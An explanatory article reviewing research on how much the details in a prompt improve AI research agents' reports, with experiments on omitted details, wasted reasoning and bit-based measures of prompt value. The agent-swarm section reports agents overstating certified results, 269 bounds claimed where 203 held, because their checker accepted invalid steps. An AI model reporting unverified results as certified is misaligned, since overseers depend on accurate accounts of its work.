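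The team checked every rewritten question by hand and corrected the 6% that sounded unnatural and the 8% that still gave away the technical term. To see whether the method produced realistic questions, they also applied it to the three researchers' final versions and asked another model to tell the results from the researchers' own first attempts. The model was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, little better than guessing.

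Three agents answered the complete and reduced questions. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch use fairly small models trained for research, while the third agent combined GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the reports, always using the criteria for the complete question:

change = score of the report from the reduced question − score of the report from the complete question

An excellent report on bleeding in general therefore scores badly if the original question was about tonsil surgery.

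### The size of each loss

The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All details removed | Loss with all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 | 63% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 | 65% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 | 60% |
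| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 | 36% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 | 28% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 | 53% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 | 44% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 | 45% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 40% |

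Not every question contained all three kinds of detail, so the columns for single omissions cover fewer questions and are only roughly comparable with the column for complete questions. On ResearchQA, vague terms lowered scores by 26% to 29% and missing scope lowered them by 19% to 24%. On DeepResearch Bench, the losses were 17% to 22% for vague terms and 8% to 11% for missing scope. On ScholarQA-Bench, four of the six losses from vague terms or missing scope were not statistically significant.

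Removing preferences made less difference, and five of the nine changes were not significant. Wen and colleagues therefore advise users to concentrate on scope and precise terms. But only 27 of the ResearchQA questions stated a preference, and a score based mainly on content may not reflect whether the user got the table they wanted, so a report that scores well could still annoy the student.

Removing everything at once lowered DR Tulu's average score by 50 points, far more than the single omissions would suggest. About 55% of the ResearchQA questions had a scope limit that the rewriting model could remove, 48% had a technical term and 5% had a preference. Given those shares, the losses from the three separate edits would together have lowered the average by only about 21 points. Missing details may do more harm together, but the rewriting instructions probably explain part of the gap. The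 instruction for the last version was to remove "all the important details", which goes further than the three separate edits. A user who forgets one detail risks a loss closer to those from the single edits.

These results are about the first few details in a request. The complete question about tonsil surgery has only 18 words, and removing one of them, which a user could add in seconds, cut DR Tulu's score from 83 to 42. The experiment never extended a complete question into a page-long brief, so it can't show how much another 300 words would improve the report.

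### Why some omissions do no harm

Some reports were just as good when the request left out a detail. One question asked how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Without the words "moderate-to-severe", DR Tulu still discussed severe cases and kept its perfect score, presumably because the research on methotrexate for eczema is mostly about such cases. Another question asked about treating zeolite, a mineral, with sodium hydroxide. When the question mentioned only "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base", DR Tulu still discussed the right substances and its score rose from 59 to 84, though a single rise like this could be chance.

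The report strayed from the intended topic when the usual meaning of the request was not the one the user intended. Without the mention of tonsil surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, with some discussion of nosebleeds. Without the name of the fungus, it covered two kinds of fungal structure, one of them irrelevant to the question, and the report's score fell from 75 to 25.

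Searching for longer didn't bring the agents back to the intended question. An agent can't learn from the literature on bleeding which patients the user has in mind. Wen and colleagues traced the words in each search query to the user's question, earlier searches or documents the agent had already found. When scope or several details were missing, a smaller share of the words came from the question and a larger share usually came from none of the three, which suggests that the agent supplied them from its training. With all details removed, agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but didn't take more search terms from them.

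Supplying details during the research usually helps. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) shortened detailed questions and let agents ask a simulated user for what was missing. Asking improved the match with the intended report in 74% of cases and worsened it in 20%.

### Well-sourced reports on the wrong question

Missing details had no clear effect on the quality of citations. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany. With all details removed, precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Tongyi doesn't give explicit citations, so it isn't included in the comparison.

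Citation precision measures whether sources support a report's claims, not whether the report answers the user's question. An agent that writes about lung bleeding instead of tonsil surgery can still score well if it finds good studies of lung bleeding and describes them correctly.

Even when the question was complete, about half of the documents DR Tulu cited and three in ten of those GPT-5.4 cited did not support the claims they were cited for, so users still need to check them. Better wording helped the agents choose the right topic but didn't make their citations more reliable.

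Suppose the student asks about "students" and the agent includes studies of both primary schools and universities. She could spend four hours opening all 120 references, find that each one supports its sentence, and still have a review she can't use. She should first look at the ages and countries in the included studies, which might take ten minutes, and check the references only if the studies fit her question.

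This is harder for someone new to a field. Wen and colleagues point out that a user who discovers a missing detail only after reading a long report has to work out what went wrong before she can ask again. In the tonsil example, the report still discussed the right drug, its safety and how well it stops bleeding. A reader who didn't know that lungs and throats need different treatment might not notice the mismatch, and accurate citations would give her more reason to trust the report.

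### A checklist for everyday requests

*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026), a smaller experiment, tested three kinds of prompt on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, using summarising, explaining, planning and coding tasks. The raw prompts were as short as "Plan a vacation in Europe". The checklist prompts added rules, context and an answer format. For the holiday, these included seven days, two adults, a budget of about $2,500, vegetarian-friendly food, no driving and a day-by-day itinerary. The third kind required the model to ask for details before it started.

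| Prompt | Average score out of 8 | Average tokens | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 962 | 1.00 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 683 | 1.00 |
| Clarifying questions | 6.67 | 937 | 1.96 |

A turn is one message from the user and one reply. Token counts include the prompt and the answer. The checklist made prompts longer but usually made answers shorter, because it specified what to leave out.

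Two-thirds of the saving in tokens came from a single pair of trials. Grok produced 4,676 tokens when asked to "Generate code for user input" and 179 when asked for a short Python program that checks whether a word reads the same backwards. The two prompts also describe different tasks, since nobody could infer the word checker from the raw version. It is therefore hard to attribute the large improvement in coding scores, from 4.67 to 7.83, to better wording alone.

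Despite its title, the experiment can't show that checklists reduce back-and-forth, because the raw prompts took one turn only because the team never followed up on weak answers. There were only 72 trials, and team members scored the answers knowing which prompt had produced them, so the results at most suggest that a few sentences of detail help with ordinary tasks. The advantage over clarifying questions also varied by model. Claude scored slightly higher when it asked questions, while Grok often asked relevant questions but sometimes strayed from the task in its final answers.

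### When longer conversations go with better results

A good result isn't worth the same to a user if it took ten times as much effort. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, rate a session by the quality of its result relative to the effort of the interaction:

productivity = z(quality) − z(interaction cost)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session one standard deviation above average in quality and half a standard deviation below average in cost scores 1.5. The cost is

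the user's tokens + 0.5 × the agent's tokens

The agent's words count for half because people read faster than they write. By this measure, reading a 12,000-word report takes as much effort as writing 6,000 words, so even a long brief takes little effort by comparison.

Imai and colleagues applied the measure to four kinds of task. Results of the same quality could require very different amounts of interaction. Among the best travel plans, for example, the amount ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference. Whether sessions with more interaction produced better work depended on the task.

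| Task | Correlation between cost and quality |
|---|---|
| Writing about related research | +0.55 |
| Planning a trip | +0.27 |
| Analysing tables of data | −0.13 |
| Testing a hypothesis and charting the result | −0.48 |

Of these tasks, writing about related research is the closest to the student's literature review, and it had the strongest link between more interaction and better results. That counts somewhat against the claim that users should put everything into one request. People may have used the extra exchanges to add studies, change the emphasis or decide what the text should argue. In the charting task, long sessions may instead have meant that the user was stuck.

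But the correlation doesn't show that talking longer improved the text. More conscientious users may both write more and get better results. The measure adds up all of a user's words, so a detailed first message and ten later corrections can count the same. It also rises when the agent writes a fuller text, which may get a higher quality score. Comparing one careful request with several rounds of revision would have required separating the first message from the rest.

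In the most productive quarter of sessions, agents asked more clarifying questions early on and users had less to repair later. This is also a correlation, and the research-writing sessions used older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The cost formula leaves out the effort of checking an answer. If the student spent four hours checking her 120 references, the formula would give her session the same cost as if she had opened none of them. Users' impressions are not a reliable substitute for this missing measure. In the charting task, people whose sessions had cost more were more confident in their results, even when the quality was the same. A long exchange may therefore make users less inclined to check a result without giving them a better reason to trust it.

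### Instructions that add work but no quality

Stating a requirement usually helps. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models satisfied a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt left it out. But models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many, and retrying helps little. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* found that five attempts let models handle only one or two more constraints.

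Other instructions concern only how hard the agent should work, not what the result should be. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested them on 24 small programming tasks with six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5. In most of the 4,644 valid runs, the goal, acceptance criteria and test stayed the same, and only the extra instructions changed. Tests hidden from the agents then checked the code. The table shows how much the open models reasoned, relative to runs with the plain prompt.

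| Extra instruction | Amount of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
| Think very deeply and verify every step | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Be absolutely certain of the result | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| The same requirements again in other words | About the same |
| Make the smallest sufficient change and stop when the tests pass | 0.5 to 1.2 times |

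Repeating the requirements made the prompt much longer but hardly changed the work, so length itself wasn't the problem. Asking for several approaches took one sentence and had the largest effect. Agents typically worked through and discarded about three alternatives, and implemented only one approach. Their success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% for the plain prompt, and the difference was not statistically significant.

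The tasks were easy enough that the plain prompt left little room for improvement, and the experiment could detect only differences of about 2.8 percentage points or more. Weinberger and Hozez included almost no tasks with a real choice of design, where comparing approaches seems most likely to help. They accept that users should ask for a comparison when they want one. If the student wants to know whether trials and surveys reach different conclusions, the comparison is part of the result she needs. If she only wants a good review, asking the agent to draft three outlines internally and pick the best may just make her wait longer.

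Missing information did more damage than any of these instructions. One version of the prompt gave only the area of the project where something was producing wrong results and a request to improve the situation. Success fell to 83%, the lowest rate in the experiment, and reasoning rose by 44%. The drop in success is still small compared with the losses in research reports, probably because a coding agent can run the project's tests and see what fails, while the student's agent has no test that fails when it includes the wrong age group.

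A request to be efficient can also cause failures when the task description is incomplete. In a follow-up experiment, one task's description left out some requirements, which were in a file elsewhere in the project. All five attempts succeeded with the plain prompt. With a prompt to stop as soon as the tests passed, three of five failed because the agent never opened the file.

Wrong details can also do harm. A false hint about where the fault lay led agents to reason 2.6 times as much as with the plain prompt, whereas a paragraph of irrelevant background made almost no difference. This matters for technical terms, which were among the most valuable details in the research questions, because a plausible but wrong term can direct a search as precisely as the right one. If the student isn't sure whether she wants studies of "sleep quality" or "sleep duration", she may do better to ask how long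 teenagers sleep on school nights.

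## How can the value of a prompt be measured?

Wen and colleagues measured the value of a detail in a prompt by removing it and seeing how far the report's score fell. This works for a particular question and set of grading criteria, but it doesn't account for the extra work an agent could have done to produce the same report without the detail. A more general measure has to count that work.

### Length and writing time

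A prompt's length and the time spent writing it are the easiest things to measure. Length is misleading because a few relevant words can make a large difference. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, tested small models on tasks that require software tools over several turns. For one model, adding a few instructions suited to these tasks raised the score about as much as further training typically does, or more. Pass compares a short but powerful prompt to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message.

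But a lot of extra text can make the work more expensive without improving the result. Many programmers keep a file of background and house rules that a coding agent reads before each task. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), these files consistently raised the cost and the number of steps, with no statistically significant effect on success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness across three Python projects, although it couldn't rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary test runs, so context can be useful even if the result doesn't improve. In the writing tests of *HoWToBench* (2026), longer inputs were associated with lower scores, but harder tasks may have had longer inputs.

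Writing time measures the user's effort, not what the prompt achieves. A sleep researcher can type "actigraphy", the technical term for measuring sleep with wrist monitors, in two seconds. A doctoral student might need half an hour of reading to find the word, but it helps the agent equally in both cases.

### The share of a text that a prompt explains

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, look at how well the prompt predicts the finished text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. In information theory, a less probable text contains more information:

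information in bits = −log₂(probability of the text)

The score is the share of this information that the prompt accounts for:

score = (information without the prompt − information with the prompt) / information without the prompt

If a text contains 100 bits without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 0.6.

To test the score, Xie and colleagues had models write news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. The models received a complete human draft to polish, a summary, a title or, except for poems, only a subject. Scores generally decreased in that order. People compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the score in 96% of cases about which text had more human input. But the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the hardest comparisons.

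This score can't measure how much easier the prompt made the work. A prompt that accounts for 60 of 100 bits gets the same score as one that accounts for 600 of 1,000. The highest scores also go to people who hand over a finished draft, which leaves the model the least to do. Xie and colleagues say the score measures informational contribution, and they leave the effectiveness of prompts for later work.

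### Bits of prompt value

Pass starts with the same comparison but doesn't divide by the information in the text. For a model that answers without reasoning first, the value of a prompt is

value in bits = log₂(probability of the result with the prompt / probability without it)

A prompt's value can be measured in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of a particular result. If a prompt raises that chance from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 16, the result is 64 times as likely, and since 64 is 2⁶, the prompt is worth 6 bits. A misleading prompt lowers the chance and has a negative value.

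The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given text. One text is informative about another if having the first shortens the program needed to output the second. No general method can compute this length, so Pass replaces the general-purpose computer with the language model. The "program" is then a record of the random choices that lead the model to write the text. Pass proves that the shortest such record is less than two bits longer than −log₂ of the text's probability. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this logarithm.

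### Charging for thinking

Reasoning models generate "thinking" before they answer. A good hint may therefore reduce the amount of thinking needed as well as make the right answer more likely. Comparing the model with and without the hint after equal amounts of thinking would miss that reduction. Pass lets the model without the hint think for longer, but penalizes the extra thinking.

For a single run, the difficulty of a result is the lowest value of this sum over all the points where the thinking could stop:

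−log₂(chance of the result) + log₂(cost of the attempt)

Computation is counted in token-equivalents, a unit that allows for some tokens taking less computation to process than others. The measure uses the logarithm of this count, so doubling the computation adds one bit, as does halving the chance of success.

These invented figures show how it works:

| | Cost of an attempt | Chance of the result | Cost divided by chance |
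|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt, stopping early | 2,000 | 1% | 200,000 |
| Without the prompt, stopping later | 16,000 | 25% | 64,000 |
| Without the prompt, stopping last | 40,000 | 50% | 80,000 |
| With the prompt | 500 | 50% | 1,000 |

The last column gives the expected cost of reproducing the result, including failed attempts. For example, if an attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, success takes four tries on average. Without the prompt, the expected cost at the best stopping point is 64,000. With the prompt it is 1,000, or 64 times less, so the prompt is worth 6 bits. One bit comes from doubling the chance of success and five from reducing the cost of each attempt by a factor of 32. In general, if a prompt is worth b bits, reproducing the result without it typically costs 2^b times as much.

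This is the retry formula from *GDPval* without the reviewing, as if the user could recognise the right result for free.

Pass's main cost formula also leaves out the user's time. It counts only the computer's work in reading the prompt. In his experiment, generating a token counts as 32 times as much work as reading one, so a 640-token brief adds only as much to an attempt as 20 generated tokens, even though the student spent an hour writing it.

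### Why the median run?

Thinking is partly random, so the amount of thinking differs from run to run. Suppose the amounts for five runs without the prompt are 3,000, 40,000, 64,000, 90,000 and 700,000. Pass uses the median, 64,000, and does the same for the runs with the prompt.

An average chance of success could depend on "the one thought in a billion" that happens to hit on the decisive idea, and estimating it could take an enormous number of runs. Pass raises this problem about a related measure in Achille and Soatto's *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), which treats information as whatever speeds up the search for a solution. For tasks with a checkable answer, the measure divides computing time by the chance of finding a verified answer within that time, using the time limit that makes this ratio smallest. The smallest ratio may come from very rare lucky runs.

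Estimating the median takes far fewer runs. By Pass's theorem, 64 runs with the prompt and 64 without give at least a 97.6% chance that each sample median lies between the true 30th and 70th percentiles of its own distribution. That range can still be wide if costs vary a lot.

### Twelve school mathematics problems

Pass tried the measure on 12 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions with worked solutions. In one problem, someone sees 300 birds at a lake. The number doubles on the second day and falls by 200 on the third, and the task is to find the total over the three days. The prompt was the first step of the worked solution, which in this problem was that there were 600 birds on the second day. A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted each problem 64 times with the first step and 64 times without it.

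Pass calculated the value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of difficulty. In six of the 12 problems, the correct first step had positive value at all three. In the other six, its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. The step may have repeated what the model would soon have worked out, or led it to a worse approach. In some problems, it helped in the easier runs and hurt in the harder ones, or the reverse, which the median alone would not show.

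The six clear successes also show why a measure of a prompt's value has to account for how much thinking the model needs. In five of them, the hint made the correct answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, so it would have counted as harmful under a measure based only on probability, including Xie and colleagues' score. But with the hint, the model needed less thinking to reach a point where the correct answer was likely.

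Pass then recalculated the values as if the model's thinking already existed and the model only had to reread it, which takes much less computation. In several problems the hint's advantage almost disappeared, so the hint had mainly saved work that the model could do by itself. In others much of the advantage remained, which suggests that the hint had steered the model towards the answer.

The experiment is an illustration. Half of the correct hints were useless in it, but that share may differ elsewhere. The model had to produce only a single number, which is far simpler than a literature review. Pass also inserted the hint into the model's own thinking, as though the model had written it. In a preliminary comparison, the same hint had much less effect in the user's message, where a user of a chat product would put it.

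### The result must be fixed in advance

To calculate a prompt's value, someone first has to say which result it is for. This is easy for the bird problem, because the answer is 1,300. It is harder for the report on school start times, because the student would accept many versions, and the chance of getting any particular one word for word is practically zero, even with an excellent brief.

A user could measure a prompt's value by how much more likely it makes the report that the agent wrote, but a bad prompt can then score well. For example, a request that mistakenly asks for studies of university students makes a report on university students much more likely, so it has a high value for that report. Someone still has to decide whether the report is worth having, because the measure covers only how much the prompt helped to produce it.

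Pass suggests replacing the exact text with a verdict where a reliable checker exists. The target is then any proof that a proof checker accepts, for example, and the value of the prompt becomes

log₂(median cost of reaching an accepted result without the prompt / median cost with it)

This version needs no token probabilities, which many commercial products don't release. For a literature review, a program could check whether the report includes a known set of trials and excludes children under 13. It couldn't check whether the discussion is sound, so the measured value would cover only part of what the student wants.

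### Random codes that raise the score

Pass points out that padding can also inflate a prompt's value. Suppose a model can prove a theorem without help, and someone attaches a long random string to the proof and includes the same string in the prompt. The model can easily copy the string from the prompt but would almost never guess it otherwise, so the prompt gets a high value even though it contributes nothing to the mathematics.

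Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tested this weakness in Xie and colleagues' score. They asked seven models to write news articles from a title, then from a title and eight random codes that the article had to include, such as "PX-7A9-A11". The codes raised the average score by 13 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the model. With one model, a title and eight codes scored higher than a summary of the article's key ideas.

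The padded and unpadded articles had different wording, so Amin and colleagues also scored the same padded article twice, giving the scoring model the full prompt the first time and the prompt without the codes the second time. The same articles from one model averaged 85% human contribution when scored with the full prompt and 15% when scored without the codes.

The reason is that the score is a weighted average over the parts of a text, and unpredictable parts weigh more. Suppose the body of an article contains 400 units of information and scores 0.40, while a line of codes contains 100 units and scores 0.95. The article as a whole scores

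0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The line of codes may be only a few words long, but it counts for a fifth of the total.

Research reports are full of text that is hard to guess but easy to copy, such as authors' names, sample sizes and trial registration numbers. Some of it matters a great deal, so ignoring rare strings would also remove real contributions. Pass proposes having another model reword the result before scoring, in the hope that this will remove meaningless padding, but he hasn't tested the idea.

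### Who wrote the prompt?

Suppose the student works out her ten requirements herself, while a classmate asks a chatbot for a list and pastes in the same ten. Their prompts and reports are identical, so any method that uses only these must give both students the same score. If the student's true contribution is 0.8 and her classmate's is zero, the score is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case error of such a method is at least half the contribution in question. A better scoring model can't reduce this error, which can be reduced only with evidence of how the prompt was produced, such as a revision history.

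This is a serious objection to using such scores for grades or copyright. It doesn't affect prompt value in Pass's sense, which covers any outside input, whoever or whatever produced it, so the classmate's list counts because it helps the agent as much as the student's.

Another approach is to trace requirements through a conversation. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, used language models to identify who introduced or changed each requirement in 638 conversations with chatbots. The chatbots did only 11% to 26% of the shaping of goals, though their share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims. In a sample of 30 requirements that users introduced, 60% were responses to a draft or other material from the AI. Scoring only the opening request would miss these. Tracing can capture them, but it can't show whether a user got an idea from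 a different chatbot.

Pass's measure can also cover a conversation by valuing each message given everything before it and adding the values. The total doesn't include the user's effort in reading a draft and deciding what to say next, which is much of what the user contributes after the first request.

### What a prompt is worth to the user

The student cares less about how many tokens her prompt saves than about whether she gets a better review for less effort. Her own measure is

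value to the user = benefit of a better fit + review and correction avoided − specification cost

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation to questions that an agent might ask. A question is worth the expected improvement in the outcome minus the effort of answering it. Information that wouldn't change what the agent does therefore has no value, even if it is surprising. The improvement depends on both the stakes and how much uncertainty the answer removes. In the paper's experiments, a correct medical diagnosis counted ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal.

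An invented case shows how far the two measures can differ. The student's department requires a random 12-character project code on the cover of every review, and she wants only studies of 13- to 18-year-olds. Without instructions, the agent chooses the right age range half the time. She adds one line to her prompt for each requirement, and the target is a report that meets both.

If each of the code's 12 characters is one of 32 possibilities, the agent has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of guessing the code, so supplying it is worth 60 bits. Supplying the age range raises the agent's chance of getting the range right from a half to nearly one, which is worth about one bit.

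| Line in the prompt | Value relative to the model | Time saved for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Project code | 60 bits | None |
| Age range | 1 bit | 28.5 minutes on average |

She could type the code on the cover herself just as quickly, so that line saves her no time. Stating the age range takes three minutes. If she leaves it out, she has a 50% chance of having to spend three minutes on a correction and an hour reading a second draft, which averages 31.5 minutes. Stating the age range therefore saves her 28.5 minutes on average, even though it contains only one-sixtieth as many bits as the code.

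Bits also measure ratios rather than the minutes and money the student gains or loses. A prompt that cuts the token-equivalents needed for a result from 64 to one is worth 6 bits, as is one that cuts them from 64,000 to 1,000. Even for an expensive run, the saving can be small compared with the work of reviewing. A 6-bit prompt would save $9.84 on a run that would otherwise cost $10. At the $46 an hour that Perplexity's researchers used, that pays for about 13 minutes of a 109-minute review.

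The two measures are closer when computation is the main expense and a program can check the result, as in a long search for a formal proof. For a research report, the user's measure is the relevant one but harder to calculate. Wen and colleagues measured how well reports fitted the complete question, but a language model made the edits, so there was no human writing time to record. *GDPval* estimated review time but did not vary the requests.

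Time saved on review also isn't always a gain, since a user may read less simply because a detailed brief makes her trust the report. Lijo handles this by comparing the time saved with the additional errors that get through:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / additional errors per task

Suppose a fuller brief saves the student 18 minutes per report, but three more reports in every hundred contain an error she misses. The brief then saves her 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03) for each additional report with a missed error, so it is worth writing only if fixing such an error takes less than ten hours.

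To measure a prompt's value, researchers could randomly assign people to write short or full requests and time them from the first word of the request until they have a report they are willing to use. Auditors who didn't know which request had produced each report could then look for remaining errors. Asking people how much time they saved wouldn't be enough. Lijo notes that in a study by the research organisation METR, developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points.

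## Do more capable agents make a user's prompt worth more or less?

Pass's measure compares a model that has the prompt with the same model without it, so the value of the same prompt can change when the model improves. Some of a prompt is help with method, such as which databases to search or how to check a citation. The rest is information about what the user wants, such as the age range and the kinds of study she accepts. A better agent can work out more of the method by itself, but being better at research doesn't help it know which age range she has in mind, so information about what she wants should keep its value for longer.

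### A line about method and a line about age

Suppose the student adds two lines to her request. One tells the agent to open every study before citing it, and the other limits the review to 13- to 18-year-olds. In this invented example, a weaker agent produces a sound review 10% of the time without the first line and 40% of the time with it. A stronger agent usually opens the studies anyway, so the line raises its rate only from 85% to 90%. If she leaves out the age range, both agents guess it correctly half the time.

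| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the line about method | 2 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Value of the age range | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| How much the age range raises the chance of a usable first report | From 20% to 40% | From 45% to 90% |
| Review time the age range saves if she reruns the request until a report is usable | 75 minutes | 33 minutes |

The last two rows are for a prompt that already includes the line about method and a review that takes 30 minutes. If the student has time for only one report, stating the age range helps her more with the stronger agent, because fewer of its reports fail for other reasons. If she can keep requesting reports until one succeeds, stating the age range saves her less time with the stronger agent, because she needs fewer attempts anyway.

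A stronger agent might also guess missing details better. It may know, for example, which ages studies of school start times usually cover. But in the model by Castro and colleagues, an agent that knows the whole population's preferences still can't tell where one user falls. Results from Wen and colleagues support the same conclusion. On two of their three benchmarks, the agent built on GPT-5.4 lost at least as large a share of its score when details were missing as agents with much smaller models. This evidence is weak because the GPT-5.4 agent also scored lower than the others on the complete questions in those two benchmarks.

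### Prompts before and after a model upgrade

The most direct experiment on this question used image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 37,000 prompts from 3,750 people. Some participants had to copy a picture as closely as possible, and others designed a logo from a short client brief. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote every prompt. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

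People did better with DALL-E 3 on both tasks. They also wrote prompts that were about 24% longer, although nobody had told them which model they were using. To find out how much of the improvement came from these changes, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. They could then split the total gain into two parts:

model effect = old prompts on the new model − old prompts on the old model

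prompting effect = new prompts on the new model − old prompts on the new model

For the copying task, a program scored how similar each picture was to the target. The upgrade raised the average score by 0.0164. Running the old prompts on the new model raised it by 0.0084, and the new prompts added 0.0079.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain from the better model | 51% | 93% |
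| Share of the gain from changed prompts | 48% | 7% |
| Effect of automatic rewriting on the gain | 58% smaller | 3% larger, not statistically significant |

When a user has to copy a picture, the model's only information about the picture comes from the prompt. The longer prompts had the same proportion of nouns and adjectives as the shorter ones, so people were probably adding description rather than padding. When the researchers ran the longer prompts on DALL-E 2, the results were no better than those from prompts written for that model. The extra detail helped only with a model that could use it, so a better model can make information about what the user wants more valuable.

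The logo result is weak evidence that users' wishes matter little in creative work, because the scoring made that outcome likely. A language model compared pairs of logos and chose the one that better satisfied the client's brief, so a participant's own taste counted only if it matched the model's choices. When the researchers asked people to compare about 19,000 pairs, the raters often disagreed. A designer who wanted a particular kind of logo might have found that her wording mattered much more than the reported 7%.

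Automatic rewriting failed at copying for a related reason. GPT-4 didn't know what the target picture looked like, so the details it added often didn't fit. The extra details did no harm when the task was a logo, which has no single correct version. The same should apply to research agents that expand a one-line request into a full brief. They can improve the plan for the work, but they are guessing when they fill in the age range.

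Both image models are old, and the copying experiment dates from December 2023. Its estimate of the prompting effect is imprecise, and some of the effect may come from people learning how to word prompts for DALL-E 3. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "every model is going to have its idiosyncrasies that you need to learn." Such knowledge goes out of date, as it did for the Midjourney users in Lin's study when a new version came out.

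### How much effort a better model deserves

Jahani and colleagues also model how much effort a user should put into prompting. The quality of the result is

quality = 1 − e^(−θ × s × x)

where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill at prompting and x is her effort. If each unit of effort costs k, her best choice is

x = ln(θ × s / k) / (θ × s)

In their 2025 preprint, Jahani and colleagues wrote that this effort rises as the model improves. In the published version they wrote only that it may change, which is correct, because it rises and then falls. With s at 1 and k at 0.05, the best effort is 6.9 units when θ is 0.1, about 7.4 at 0.14, 4.6 at 0.5 and 3.0 at 1. With a very weak model, hardly any effort is worthwhile. More is worthwhile with a slightly better model, but with a very good one, a little effort is enough to get close to a perfect result.

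The longer prompts for DALL-E 3 fit the rising part of this curve. Today's research agents may be past the peak for many tasks, though nobody has measured where they fall on it. The formula also treats all effort as the same. In practice, the student could stop explaining how to search the literature and use some of the time she saves to describe the studies she wants.

### Research agents without scientific instructions

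In some fields, agents already seem to need almost no help with method. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of coding agents to work on six areas of optimisation and physical science. They used publicly available models, mostly Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and supplied no scientific ideas.

Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote prompts that name a topic or a whole field, sometimes with exclusions, and published them with the typos left in to show that they had written them without special care. The agents had to value the importance of results over their number, have fresh agents review their findings, keep useful negative results and continue until interrupted. One prompt has more than 600 words but doesn't suggest anything to prove.

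Within a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, and eight proposals for laboratory research. The collection is about 1,700 pages long. Most of the claimed results are ordinary steps forward, such as a tighter bound or an algorithm for a special case. A few are more ambitious, including a disproof of a published conjecture.

Agents did most of the checking. Reviewer agents with no memory of the work looked for mistakes, sometimes using another company's model, and the proof checker Lean verified some of the claims. This process caught serious errors. In one project, agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Agents later audited the results and found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps, and the final figure was 203.

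Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they examined themselves, but the quality of the whole collection is still uncertain. They had not yet confirmed that the statements verified in Lean matched the claims in the drafts, and they estimate that a full review would take about 160 working days, assuming three days for each paper or proposal.

The experiment shows that agents can produce research without hints, but not that hints would have been useless, because no comparison runs included an expert's ideas. Gusev and Bernal Neira advise people who have ideas to include them as directions rather than requirements. Their own prompts also contain some help with method, since the rules about fresh reviewers cover how the agents should check their work.

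Brief requests worked here partly because the two researchers would have accepted almost any correct, new and useful result in the field. If the student asked her agent to make progress on teenage sleep, she might get several good papers but nothing that fits her thesis. Leaving the choice of problems to the agents also shifted effort from writing prompts to reviewing results. The two researchers wrote their prompts without special care and were left with what they estimate as months of reviewing, an extreme case of the review-heavy regime.

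### What people contributed to the AI proofs of 2026

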